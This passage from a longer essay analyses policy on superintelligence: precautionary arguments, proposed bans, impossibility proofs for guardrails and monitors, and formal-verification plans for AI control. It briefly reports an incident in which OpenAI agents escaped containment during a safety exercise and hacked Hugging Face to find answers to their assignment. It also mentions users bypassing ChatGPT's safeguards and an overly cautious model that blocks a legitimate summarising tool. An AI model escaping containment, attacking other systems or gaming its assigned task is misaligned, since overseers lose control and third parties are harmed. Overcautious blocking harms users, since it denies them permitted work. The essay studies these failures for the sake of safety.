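People who defend statement 4 usually appeal to the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This version is modest because it leaves governments to work out which measures are worth their cost. Stronger versions forbid a technology until whoever wants to introduce it has shown that it is safe. Justifying a ban on superintelligence requires something like these stronger versions.

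The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market until its safety is certain protects patients from side effects, but other patients die of the disease in the meantime. Sunstein thought the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. A world without superintelligence would still face pandemics and nuclear war, and a superintelligence might make these more or less likely.

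Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors replied to this sort of objection in a 2014 paper, also called *The Precautionary Principle*. They would apply the principle only to ruin, meaning harm that is both irreversible and system-wide. A gambler who can lose everything should not judge a game by its average winnings, because once he is ruined he can't go on playing. If an activity carries a probability p of ruin each time, the probability of surviving n rounds is

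(1 − p)ⁿ,

which shrinks toward zero as n grows. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 years is below 1%. No benefit per round can make up for this if the game goes on forever.

The reply works well against taking such risks repeatedly, but it is less decisive about a single gamble. If building superintelligence is dangerous only once, then n = 1 in the formula and the chance of survival is 1 − p. The risk may also fall with experience. If it starts at 1% and halves each time, the total probability of ruin stays below 2%, however many times people take the risk. Whether the danger from AI is a single gamble, a shrinking risk or a constant one depends on the technology and can't be derived from the formula.

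Sunstein's objection also applies in a new form if other dangers could ruin humanity, because a ban then carries some risk of ruin too. A supporter of precaution could reply that governments should choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin and consider other benefits only to break ties. That rule is coherent and might well favour a ban. But applying it requires the probability estimates that the argument from impossibility was supposed to make unnecessary, and putting survival ahead of every other good is again a value judgement.

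Irreversibility gives some support to a temporary ban, because a government can lift a ban later but extinction is permanent. Waiting also brings irreversible losses, since people will die during the delay, and Bostrom's models are largely about weighing those deaths. Still, waiting gives people a chance to learn more before taking an irreversible step. This advantage does not depend on showing that control is impossible, and it is greatest if control is possible but nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

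### The same limits, another policy

Haider accepts nearly all of Yampolskiy's case but makes a different recommendation. Besides the paradoxical order and the containment theorem, she uses Löb's theorem. She imagines an AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and that has to design a more powerful successor, Deep Thought 2.0. It can't predict everything the successor will do, so it would need to prove that the successor's reasoning is reliable. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness, and Haider argues that trying to prove the reliability of a stronger system leads to contradictions. She concludes that people will only ever have probabilistic assurance about AI systems that redesign themselves.

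She infers from this that people should stop pursuing complete control and put their money and computing power into managing the risk. She suggests monitoring systems while they run, letting humans intervene, and using formal verification where it helps, though it can't cover everything. The aim is to detect bad behaviour early and correct it without foreseeing all of it, and she accepts a small rate of error.

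Adaptive management of this kind works well when mistakes are small enough to learn from. Air travel became very safe partly because investigators studied each crash while other aircraft kept flying. *On Controllability of AI* repeats the common view that humanity will get only one chance at the hardest control problem. If that is right, there may be no second attempt in which to apply the lesson. The choice between Haider's policy and a ban depends a good deal on whether smaller failures will come before a fatal one, and whether people will act on them. Neither Haider nor *On Controllability of AI* has a theorem about that. Haider also hopes that early warnings will keep people from rushing into superintelligence, and she offers her imperfect methods in case it arrives anyway.

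The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, takes a position between the two. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published it in October 2025 for anyone to sign. The statement, which does not mention any theorem, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

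The signatories differ widely in their politics. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October 2025. The highest count it has published, 134,015, appears in a version of its open letters list from March 2026 or later.

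The demand for scientific consensus is only partly technical. Researchers can study whether a design is controllable, but the Statement does not specify how many of them must agree, or how small the remaining risk must be before they call it safe. It also requires agreement that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which depends on how companies and governments behave as well as on what engineers know. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, makes nearly the same demand but requires only consensus that it *can* be done safely.

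Public buy-in is a political condition. Even a flawless proof of safety would not satisfy it, since people might oppose superintelligence for other reasons, such as the loss of their work or freedom. The Statement does not specify whether the public means the citizens of one country or all countries, or whether a vote, a poll or a parliament would show the public's consent.

The two conditions are hard to reconcile with the argument from impossibility. If "safely" means with a guarantee, and Yampolskiy is right that no guarantee is possible, then the scientists can never agree and the temporary prohibition is permanent. If it means "safely enough", the impossibility results no longer settle whether they could agree. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed, seems to read it the second way. In a comment quoted by The Daily Beast, he wrote that the proposal was not a ban or even a moratorium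 in the usual sense, but a requirement for "adequate safety measures".

The same ambiguity affects the evidence of public support. In a survey the institute released with the Statement, 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is "provably safe and controllable" (Fortune, 2025), and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Most people probably understand "provably" as something like "shown by good evidence". If it means "shown by mathematical proof", those who agreed might be committed to a permanent ban.

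### Plans for prohibition

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, has more detailed demands. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country for four measures:

- licences that force companies to guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, before development and again before release;
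- liability for AI companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI systems that improve themselves;
- exclusion from the market for companies that do not meet basic safety requirements.

The licence is the most technical measure, because someone must examine evidence about a system. But officials would have to choose what counts as a guarantee, and they could make the licence easy or impossible to obtain by changing that definition. Liability and market exclusion are political measures that a country could adopt without taking a view on undecidability. No court could punish an executive after human extinction, but the threat of liability might still discourage the smaller failures that lead up to it.

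Andrea Miotti, who founded the British campaign group ControlAI, calls for an outright ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". One had come that summer, when, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Such an incident is evidence that present safeguards fail. It supports precaution more directly than a theorem about all possible programs does, though it can't show that better safeguards would fail too.

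In *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), Miotti writes that no one knows how to control AIs that are vastly more competent than any human. This technical premise is about present knowledge, so it could be true today and false in ten years. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he adds the political claim that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues similarly in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then gather a coalition of states.

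The claim about national interest is the weakest part of the argument. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 2% and expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate the world may take that risk, especially if it thinks a rival will. Miotti's 2025 article compares a ban with the international effort that saved the ozone layer. In that case, manufacturers could replace the harmful chemicals and still sell refrigerators. A similar bargain on AI would need narrower systems that provide most of what people hope to get from superintelligence.

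### Responses from governments, and the problem of enforcement

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the UK Parliament to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI drew up the bill, and that such private members' bills very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was considering narrower measures on national security risks.

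A minister, Baroness Lloyd, had explained the government's thinking in January, when members of the House of Lords proposed an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She said that nobody can be sure how AI will develop over the next five, ten or twenty years, so Britain should gather evidence, test models and work with other countries. She also said that leading in the development and use of AI would "keep us safest of all". The campaigners start from much the same uncertainty but conclude that Britain should stop.

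In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently, though a later Congress could repeal the ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. President Trump, by contrast, rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's statement. IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026) reports that his administration has set up a task force to shape its approach.

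Any ban needs a definition that inspectors can apply. The definition in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence and might already cover products on sale. On the day of the Act's announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

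A narrower definition would not remove the difficulty. As Alfonseca and colleagues noted, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can recognise superintelligence in every case, so the inspectors would face a formal limit too. They could watch large data centres instead of analysing programs, but they might still miss a secret project or a method that needs less computing power. A ban can make superintelligence less likely, but it can't guarantee that nobody builds it, so Browne overstates the case in calling prohibition a "sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control. If anything short of guaranteed safety were unacceptable, as statement 4 says, a ban would be unacceptable too. Its supporters have to argue that it leaves less risk than the alternatives, which requires comparing probabilities.

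The Marketing AI Institute summarises a different objection to the Statement, from Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. If nobody can, he argues, governments will need an official place to build it. Governments already have armies and police, and he thinks giving them sole control of the technology as well may be the worst way to develop it. Ball is too quick to assume that evidence must come from a finished superintelligence, since researchers can also learn from weaker systems and from proofs about a design. But he is right that a ban with an exit condition needs an institution to decide when the condition is met, and that this institution would be extremely powerful.

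The other main drawback of a ban is losing whatever good superintelligence would have done. Aguirre thinks people can build controllable AI tools that drive scientific discovery and cure diseases, in which case a ban might sacrifice little. Alfonseca and colleagues doubted that a superintelligence could help with problems such as epidemics if people restricted it enough to verify it. If the same is true of narrower tools, some patients will die waiting for cures that a ban has delayed.

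## The 2026 proof that no guardrail enforces every rule perfectly

A government that decides against banning advanced AI can still require AI systems to follow rules. Companies already try to enforce rules on language models, which are AI systems that produce text, by adding checks called guardrails. A guardrail may be a list of banned phrases, a program trained to recognise harmful text, or a second model that checks the first one's output. Guardrails miss some outputs they should block and wrongly block others.

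Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for some rules, better engineering can never eliminate both kinds of mistake. They also set out, at unusual length, which policy conclusions their proof does not support.

### Exact guards

In the proof's model, a *generator* is a program that takes a prompt and some random choices and produces a finite string of characters as output. A *policy* is a set of forbidden outputs, and every other output is permitted. A *guard* is an algorithm that reads the prompt and the output, then blocks or passes the output.

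- A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output.
- It is *permissive* if it passes every permitted output.
- It is *exact* if it is both sound and permissive.

The theorem concerns exact guards, which are both sound and permissive. A guard can achieve soundness alone by blocking everything, or permissiveness alone by passing everything. If the generator can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can tell, for every string, whether it is forbidden.

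Any exact guard can be turned into an algorithm that decides the policy, meaning one that determines whether any given string is forbidden. The algorithm tries every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until the generator produces the string, which must happen eventually because the generator can produce any string. It then gives the guard that prompt and string, and the guard's verdict shows whether the string is forbidden. Conversely, any algorithm that decides the policy can itself serve as an exact guard.

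If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only a hundred, a programmer could add a list of corrections and have an exact guard, which the theorem rules out. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem also applies to more sophisticated guards, including language models. Random choices do not help, because any guard that uses them is wrong at least half the time on some output.

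### A banned phrase and a banned action

Suppose a bookshop doesn't want its chatbot to promise refunds, so it forbids every output that contains the phrase "full refund". This policy is decidable, and a guard can enforce it perfectly by checking each output for the phrase. But the rule poorly matches what the bookshop wants, because the guard blocks "We cannot offer a full refund" and passes "We will return all your money".

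Suppose a company's model writes programs, and the company forbids any program that would delete customers' files when run. This policy is undecidable for the same reason Alfonseca and colleagues gave about containment, with deleting files in place of harming humans.

A small change makes the company's rule decidable. If it forbids only programs that delete files within their first million steps, the guard can run each program in isolation for a million steps and check whether it deletes any.

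Amer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and allows every true one. This follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. An algorithm does exist, however, for statements that use addition but not multiplication. Another of their results, about messages that lead the recipient to do harm, applies only to an imaginary recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that it is "not a theorem about persuasion".

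### How often a guard makes mistakes

The main assumption linking the theorem to real language models is that a model can produce any finite string. Real models usually have a maximum output length, so they have only finitely many possible outputs. An exact guard then exists for every policy, even if it is only an enormous table listing the right verdict for each output. Amer and colleagues point this out. They also prove that for an undecidable policy no algorithm can produce a correct guard for every maximum length, but this leaves open whether the guard for a particular length would need little computation or far too much to be practical.

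The table is as infeasible as testing a neural network on every possible input. Another method might be more efficient, but Amer and colleagues cite a proof by Ball and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient filter may not exist even where an exact one does.

The theorem also does not set a minimum for how often a guard errs in use, because all its infinitely many mistakes may be on outputs the model almost never produces. Suppose a company wants a sound guard that wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a million. Some finite set of outputs accounts for more than 99.9999% of what the model produces. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else meets the target. Such a guard exists for every policy and every target above zero, but finding it is difficult because, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can build the right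 guard from every finite set.

Average figures can also mislead when some users are trying to obtain forbidden outputs. Amer and colleagues write α for the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, σ for the probability that the attacker succeeds, and λ for the smallest loss that a success causes. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ.

If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, who succeeds 1% of the time, and each success does 50 million euros of damage, the expected loss is 50 euros per use, however rarely the guardrail errs with everyone else. People have to measure or estimate the attack rate, the success rate and the damage, because the theorem does not supply them.

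Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a related proof about attackers in May 2026. According to a NIST press release, he proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The claim must be about systems that remain useful, since a system that refuses every request is robust against all of them. Vassilev recommends searching constantly for weaknesses, updating frequently, and planning how to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He hopes to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Like Haider's advice, his recommendations suit failures that people can recover from, such as data breaches, but not extinction.

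### Monitors

A guard judges a program before anyone runs it. A *monitor* watches the program's actions while it runs and can stop it. To enforce the rule against deleting files, the monitor stops the program when its next action would delete a file. It doesn't need to predict anything, and it is exact because it prevents every deletion and never interrupts a program that follows the rule.

Monitors can also enforce rules about sequences of actions, for example by stopping an AI agent just before its total payments exceed a thousand euros. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can determine whether any given sequence of actions is forbidden.

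The guarantee requires a precise list of forbidden actions or sequences, and a monitor that observes every action and can stop any of them. It fails when the harm lies in the content of a message. Sending an email is an ordinary action, so to stop forbidden emails the monitor must judge the text before it goes out, which is the same problem the guard faces.

Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling an AI agent's actions over screening the text that requests them. Unlike deleting a file, "endangering humanity" is not easy to define as an action. A monitor against existential risk would need a list of disastrous actions, and that list could be as incomplete as the lists of reactor failures that Weinberg distrusted.

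### Blocking too much or too little

Since every guard for an undecidable policy makes mistakes, Amer and colleagues want policy writers to say openly which mistakes are acceptable. A regulator could set a maximum error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated kind of attacker, instead of requiring that a system never give dangerous advice. If a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and the rule allows one dangerous answer in a million, people can see that officials have accepted about ten dangerous answers a day and can argue about whether that is too many.

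They also want an account of what the guard blocks by mistake. Caution that looks safe might still do harm if a research tool withholds the idea that leads to a remedy, or a security tool withholds what someone needs to recognise a weakness. They offer these as possibilities, not findings. According to *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), commercial filters do well on standard benchmarks, but researchers have examined their false alarms and their effect on usefulness less thoroughly. Mike Loukides, who writes for the technology publisher O'Reilly, gives a small example. For a couple of months he used a tool built on Anthropic's Claude every day to summarise articles from about a dozen news sites. It suddenly stopped working, and he blames overly fussy safeguards on the newest models.

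Part of the argument about caution is mathematical. Suppose a guarantee requires a guard to block every forbidden output and pass any permitted output that somebody's safety might depend on. If nobody knows which output that will be, the guard has to pass all the permitted ones. It then has to enforce the policy exactly, which is impossible if the policy is undecidable and the generator can produce any string. A weaker guarantee may still be possible. For instance, several outputs might carry the same warning, and passing one of them would be enough.

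One could argue that when the stakes are high enough, a guard should let no dangerous output through, whatever else it blocks. Amer and colleagues answer that withholding a warning or a remedy can also be dangerous. Their answer resembles Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle and has the same limit, because the two dangers may not be equally large. A government could reasonably block detailed instructions for making a pandemic virus even if this meant losing some medical research.

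They also want identifiable people with enough information, time and authority to challenge the system's verdicts, revise the policy or suspend its use. A person who merely approves each output is not enough. They don't say whether those people should work for the company, a regulator or a court.

Amer and colleagues separate these recommendations from the proof. They classify "No exact guard for this policy and output domain" as a mathematical conclusion, but regard "This deployment is safe enough" and "this technology must be prohibited" as judgements that need further evidence and argument. They would therefore not accept a ban based on an impossibility theorem alone. They also call the promise of general perfection "an ethical failure of precision". The theorem shows that the promise is false, but concluding that it is wrong to make it also requires the moral premise that people should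 not give assurances they have no grounds for.

### Certificates for safe programs

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in finite time.

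Suppose a program must never open a certain safe. If it opens the safe at step 5,000, anyone who knows that number can verify the violation by running the program that far. But a program that hasn't opened the safe after 5,000 steps may still open it at the next one. Pérez-Acle proves that although a rulebook can cover exactly the unsafe programs, no rulebook can cover exactly the safe ones.

He gives the example of a program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved the conjecture when he wrote, but a proof would serve as the certificate.

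Some rules are even harder to enforce. For example, if every customer must eventually get an answer, no rulebook can cover exactly the programs that obey this rule or exactly those that break it. A customer who is still waiting may get an answer later, and a program that has answered one customer may not answer the next.

If programs have a time limit, a gatekeeper can settle the question by running each one in isolation until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves, much as Panigrahy and Sharan did, that any gatekeeper that is always right must take roughly that long on some program. Reading the code can be quicker only if the gatekeeper sometimes abstains or makes a mistake.

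Ordinary programs seldom cause such trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions and found that 1.6% were unsafe. A trial run of eight steps missed about 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a run of 128 steps caught every unsafe program. These rates apply to random programs, not to those an AI assistant would write, and we can infer little from them about programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper.

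However, a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden one, so it doesn't have to classify every program. Some operating systems already handle extensions to their core software this way, admitting only those that a verifier can prove safe. Someone still has to decide which programs the gatekeeper must admit. A short list of required programs makes the job easy but may shut out many useful ones.

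Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require visible actions, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, because a finite record can prove that a program took them. Such rules are easier to certify but not necessarily better, since a program could publish its statement and then open the safe.

### A design that separates computing from acting

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that a different design avoids the problem. McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, distinguishes what a system can do from what its rules cover. In most AI systems, different teams manage the two, so the system has some abilities that no rule covers, and some rules concern things it cannot do.

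In the design he proposes, the part of the system that computes cannot act on the world directly. It can only send a structured request, such as one to email a certain address, to a single checkpoint. The checkpoint looks up whether the program has the necessary permission, then carries out the request or refuses it. The checkpoint never has to predict what the program will do, so Rice's theorem does not apply.

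The checkpoint works much like Amer and colleagues' exact monitor and is designed to detect every action. McCann uses a calculation to show why this matters. If a system that only monitors actions has a 1% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, its chance of missing at least one in a hundred is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A missed action isn't necessarily harmful, but AI agents often take hundreds of actions in a single task.

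McCann's *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that every action of every program in this design goes through the checkpoint. The proof assumes that the working software matches the mathematical model and that programs have no hidden ways to act, for example through a hardware fault. McCann tested the first assumption by comparing the software with its specification on random inputs. The 188th input exposed a bug, which he fixed, and he reports more than 70,000 comparisons without a disagreement. Most existing AI agents would need to be rebuilt to use the design.

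People still have to choose the rules under this design. McCann writes that a system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy", and that people have to judge whether a policy is right. Suppose a hospital gives its AI assistant permission to email patients. The checkpoint confirms the permission and sends the email, even if the dose in it is wrong. The hospital could add a guard that reads the emails, but that guard will make mistakes. Withdrawing the permission would stop the helpful emails too. The hospital still has to choose between blocking too much and too little, but now it makes part of that choice when it sets permissions.

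McCann also argues from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can judge in general whether a policy is appropriate. The theorem does not support this, because it concerns exactly defined properties of what programs do, and nobody has defined "appropriate" in that way. Amer and colleagues make a similar point about applying the theorem to "deception". People who disagree about whether software should email patients may weigh convenience and privacy differently, and could still disagree even if they knew exactly what the software would send. McCann leaves legitimacy and democratic participation outside the scope of *The Two Boundaries* and does not discuss who should set the permissions.

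## Plans to prove AI systems safe before they are used

McCann's checkpoint can confirm that a hospital's AI assistant has permission to send an email, but not that the dose in the email is right. Some researchers want a stricter checkpoint that would let an AI system act only after proof that the effects will be acceptable. They hope mathematics can make AI safer, as it did bridges. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

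Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and their 15 co-authors think testing alone is inadequate for dangerous systems. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
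- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces evidence that other people can check, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The verifier may prove that the probability of breaking the specification is below a certain figure, instead of proving that nothing can go wrong. It can also check each of the AI's outputs without anyone understanding how the AI arrived at it.

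Each part can be more or less ambitious. On the paper's scale for specifications, level 0 means having no specification. At level 3, people write exact rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state. A level 7 specification would capture everything humans might want in every context, and nobody knows how to write one.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building the checks into hardware. Processors would run only proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets the required specification. Drones and DNA synthesisers would likewise operate only with proofs of safety, so the hardware would block a terrorist group at every stage of using AI to make and release a virus.

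The best argument for these plans is that people can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical and takes only a few hundred lines of code. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust search for the proof and then check the result themselves. However intelligent the AI is, it can't construct a valid proof of something false. Rival governments could check each other's proofs in the same way. The theorems showing that no general method can verify every program are no obstacle, because engineers would design these systems so that their safety could be proved.

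### What proof has achieved

The best-known success is seL4, a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. The original proof showed that the code follows its specification, assuming that the hardware and the compiler, which translates code for the processor, work correctly. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that verified components such as seL4 later held up when testers attacked them on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the assumption about hardware matters, because attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

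AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic worked on the project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

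Each proof is quite narrow in scope. The libraries already had small test programs, which feed varied inputs to part of a library to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted these tests into specifications automatically. The proofs guarantee that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failure of the checks its programmers wrote into it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). This guarantee holds for a mathematical model of one kind of processor, RISC-V, running Linux.

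Testing could never cover so many inputs. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, and Claude wrote fixes for them. But the guarantee doesn't apply to larger inputs, parts of the library that the test never calls, or the different processors in most laptops. It also doesn't show that the library does its job, because a library that opened every photograph upside down could pass.

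Claude had unusually clear targets here. Hardly anyone disputes that a program shouldn't crash, and RISC-V has an exact published definition. Targets are even easier to specify in pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. Fermat had stated exactly what to prove, and the theorem needs no world model because it isn't about the world.

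### A drug pump, from specification to guarantee

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that gives a hospital patient a drug once an hour. The specification is that the concentration in the patient's blood must never exceed 20 milligrams per litre. The world model is that between 70% and 90% of the drug in the blood is still there an hour later. If the concentration just after one dose is c, and the next dose adds d, the new concentration is

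r × c + d, where r is between 0.7 and 0.9.

The verifier blocks any dose that would add more than 2 to the concentration of the drug in the blood. The patient starts with no drug in the blood, so the concentration starts below 20. If it is at most 20 after one dose, then after the next it is at most 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20. So it never exceeds 20, however long the treatment lasts. The proof holds even if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands, or is trying to poison the patient.

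The world model gives only a range for r, because the engineers don't know how quickly a particular patient clears the drug. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this approach sound overapproximation. The model can be very imprecise, as long as it doesn't exclude anything that can really happen.

If the patient's kidneys fail, 98% of the drug might remain after each hour. If the concentration is already 20, the next full dose raises it to 21.6. After a day of full doses it is about 51, and it keeps rising toward 100. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that the patient clears at least 10% of the drug each hour, and this patient now clears only 2%.

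The engineers could widen the range to include kidney failure, but they would then have to cut the largest dose from 2 to 0.4, because 0.98 × 20 + 0.4 = 20. At that dose, the drug level in a patient who retains 90% each hour would never rise above 4 milligrams per litre. If the drug only works above 8, the pump would help none of the patients the first model covered. It would still meet the specification, which rules out overdoses but doesn't require any benefit.

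A blood sensor would let the verifier allow larger doses when the concentration is low. For a patient within the original range, any dose between 8 − 0.7c and 20 − 0.9c keeps the concentration between 8 and 20. But the engineers would then have to assume that the sensor is accurate. If it reads 15 when the true concentration is 20, the verifier will allow a dose of 6.5, which could raise the concentration to 24.5.

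For doubts about the world model, Dalrymple and colleagues use a formula like the one for repeated risks of ruin. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that someone has proved safe for n steps will really be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For example, if ε is one in 100,000 per hour and the treatment lasts 1,000 hours, the result is about 99%. Among 10,000 such patients, the hospital should expect the model to fail at some point for up to about 100. Many of them might come to no harm, but the proof would no longer apply to them. The value of ε has to come from medical evidence.

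### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody should expect strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures of the landing software, but they had no proof that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

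Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the proposal, since a specification can set a maximum probability of harm. This reply is correct about the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson's criticism applies better to Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of AI systems that provably never lie, escape or invent bioweapons.

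Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, and proposes a second defence. A monitor would compare what happens with what the world model allows, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two disagree. In the pump example, a monitor with an accurate sensor would detect the reading of 21.6 and stop the doses, and the concentration would be back below 20 within four hours. The monitor guards against errors in the world model, which the proof can't rule out, so it would still be useful alongside a guarantee, although a commenter on Ammann's reply objected that it would be pointless. Its main weakness is that it needs time to act and a safe state to return to. Stopping the pump is fairly safe for a few hours, but no backup system can undo the spread of a virus.

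The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Dickson writes that precisely predicting how a new virus affects people requires simulating the virus and an entire human body over years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell pushed the limits of the field. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that such proposals would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

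Ammann replies that nobody needs that much precision to show that a virus can't infect humans. It would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it in. She admits that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but a cautious model like this can be far simpler than an exact one. Still, "cannot infect a human" is a much narrower specification than "harmless", since a virus that destroyed the world's wheat would pass.

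*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains support for both sides. It proposes machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires only a list of those pathogens. It also proposes having an AI verify that the risk of harmful applications of a DNA sequence stays below a set bound, which requires a model of everything people might do with the sequence. Dickson's objections are strong against the second proposal but weak against the first. Still, a list can't include a pathogen that nobody has thought of, and a superintelligence might design one.

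The same difficulty arises even in software. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that a program can come with a proof that nobody can break into it. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, because the proof would need to cover every system the program might contact.

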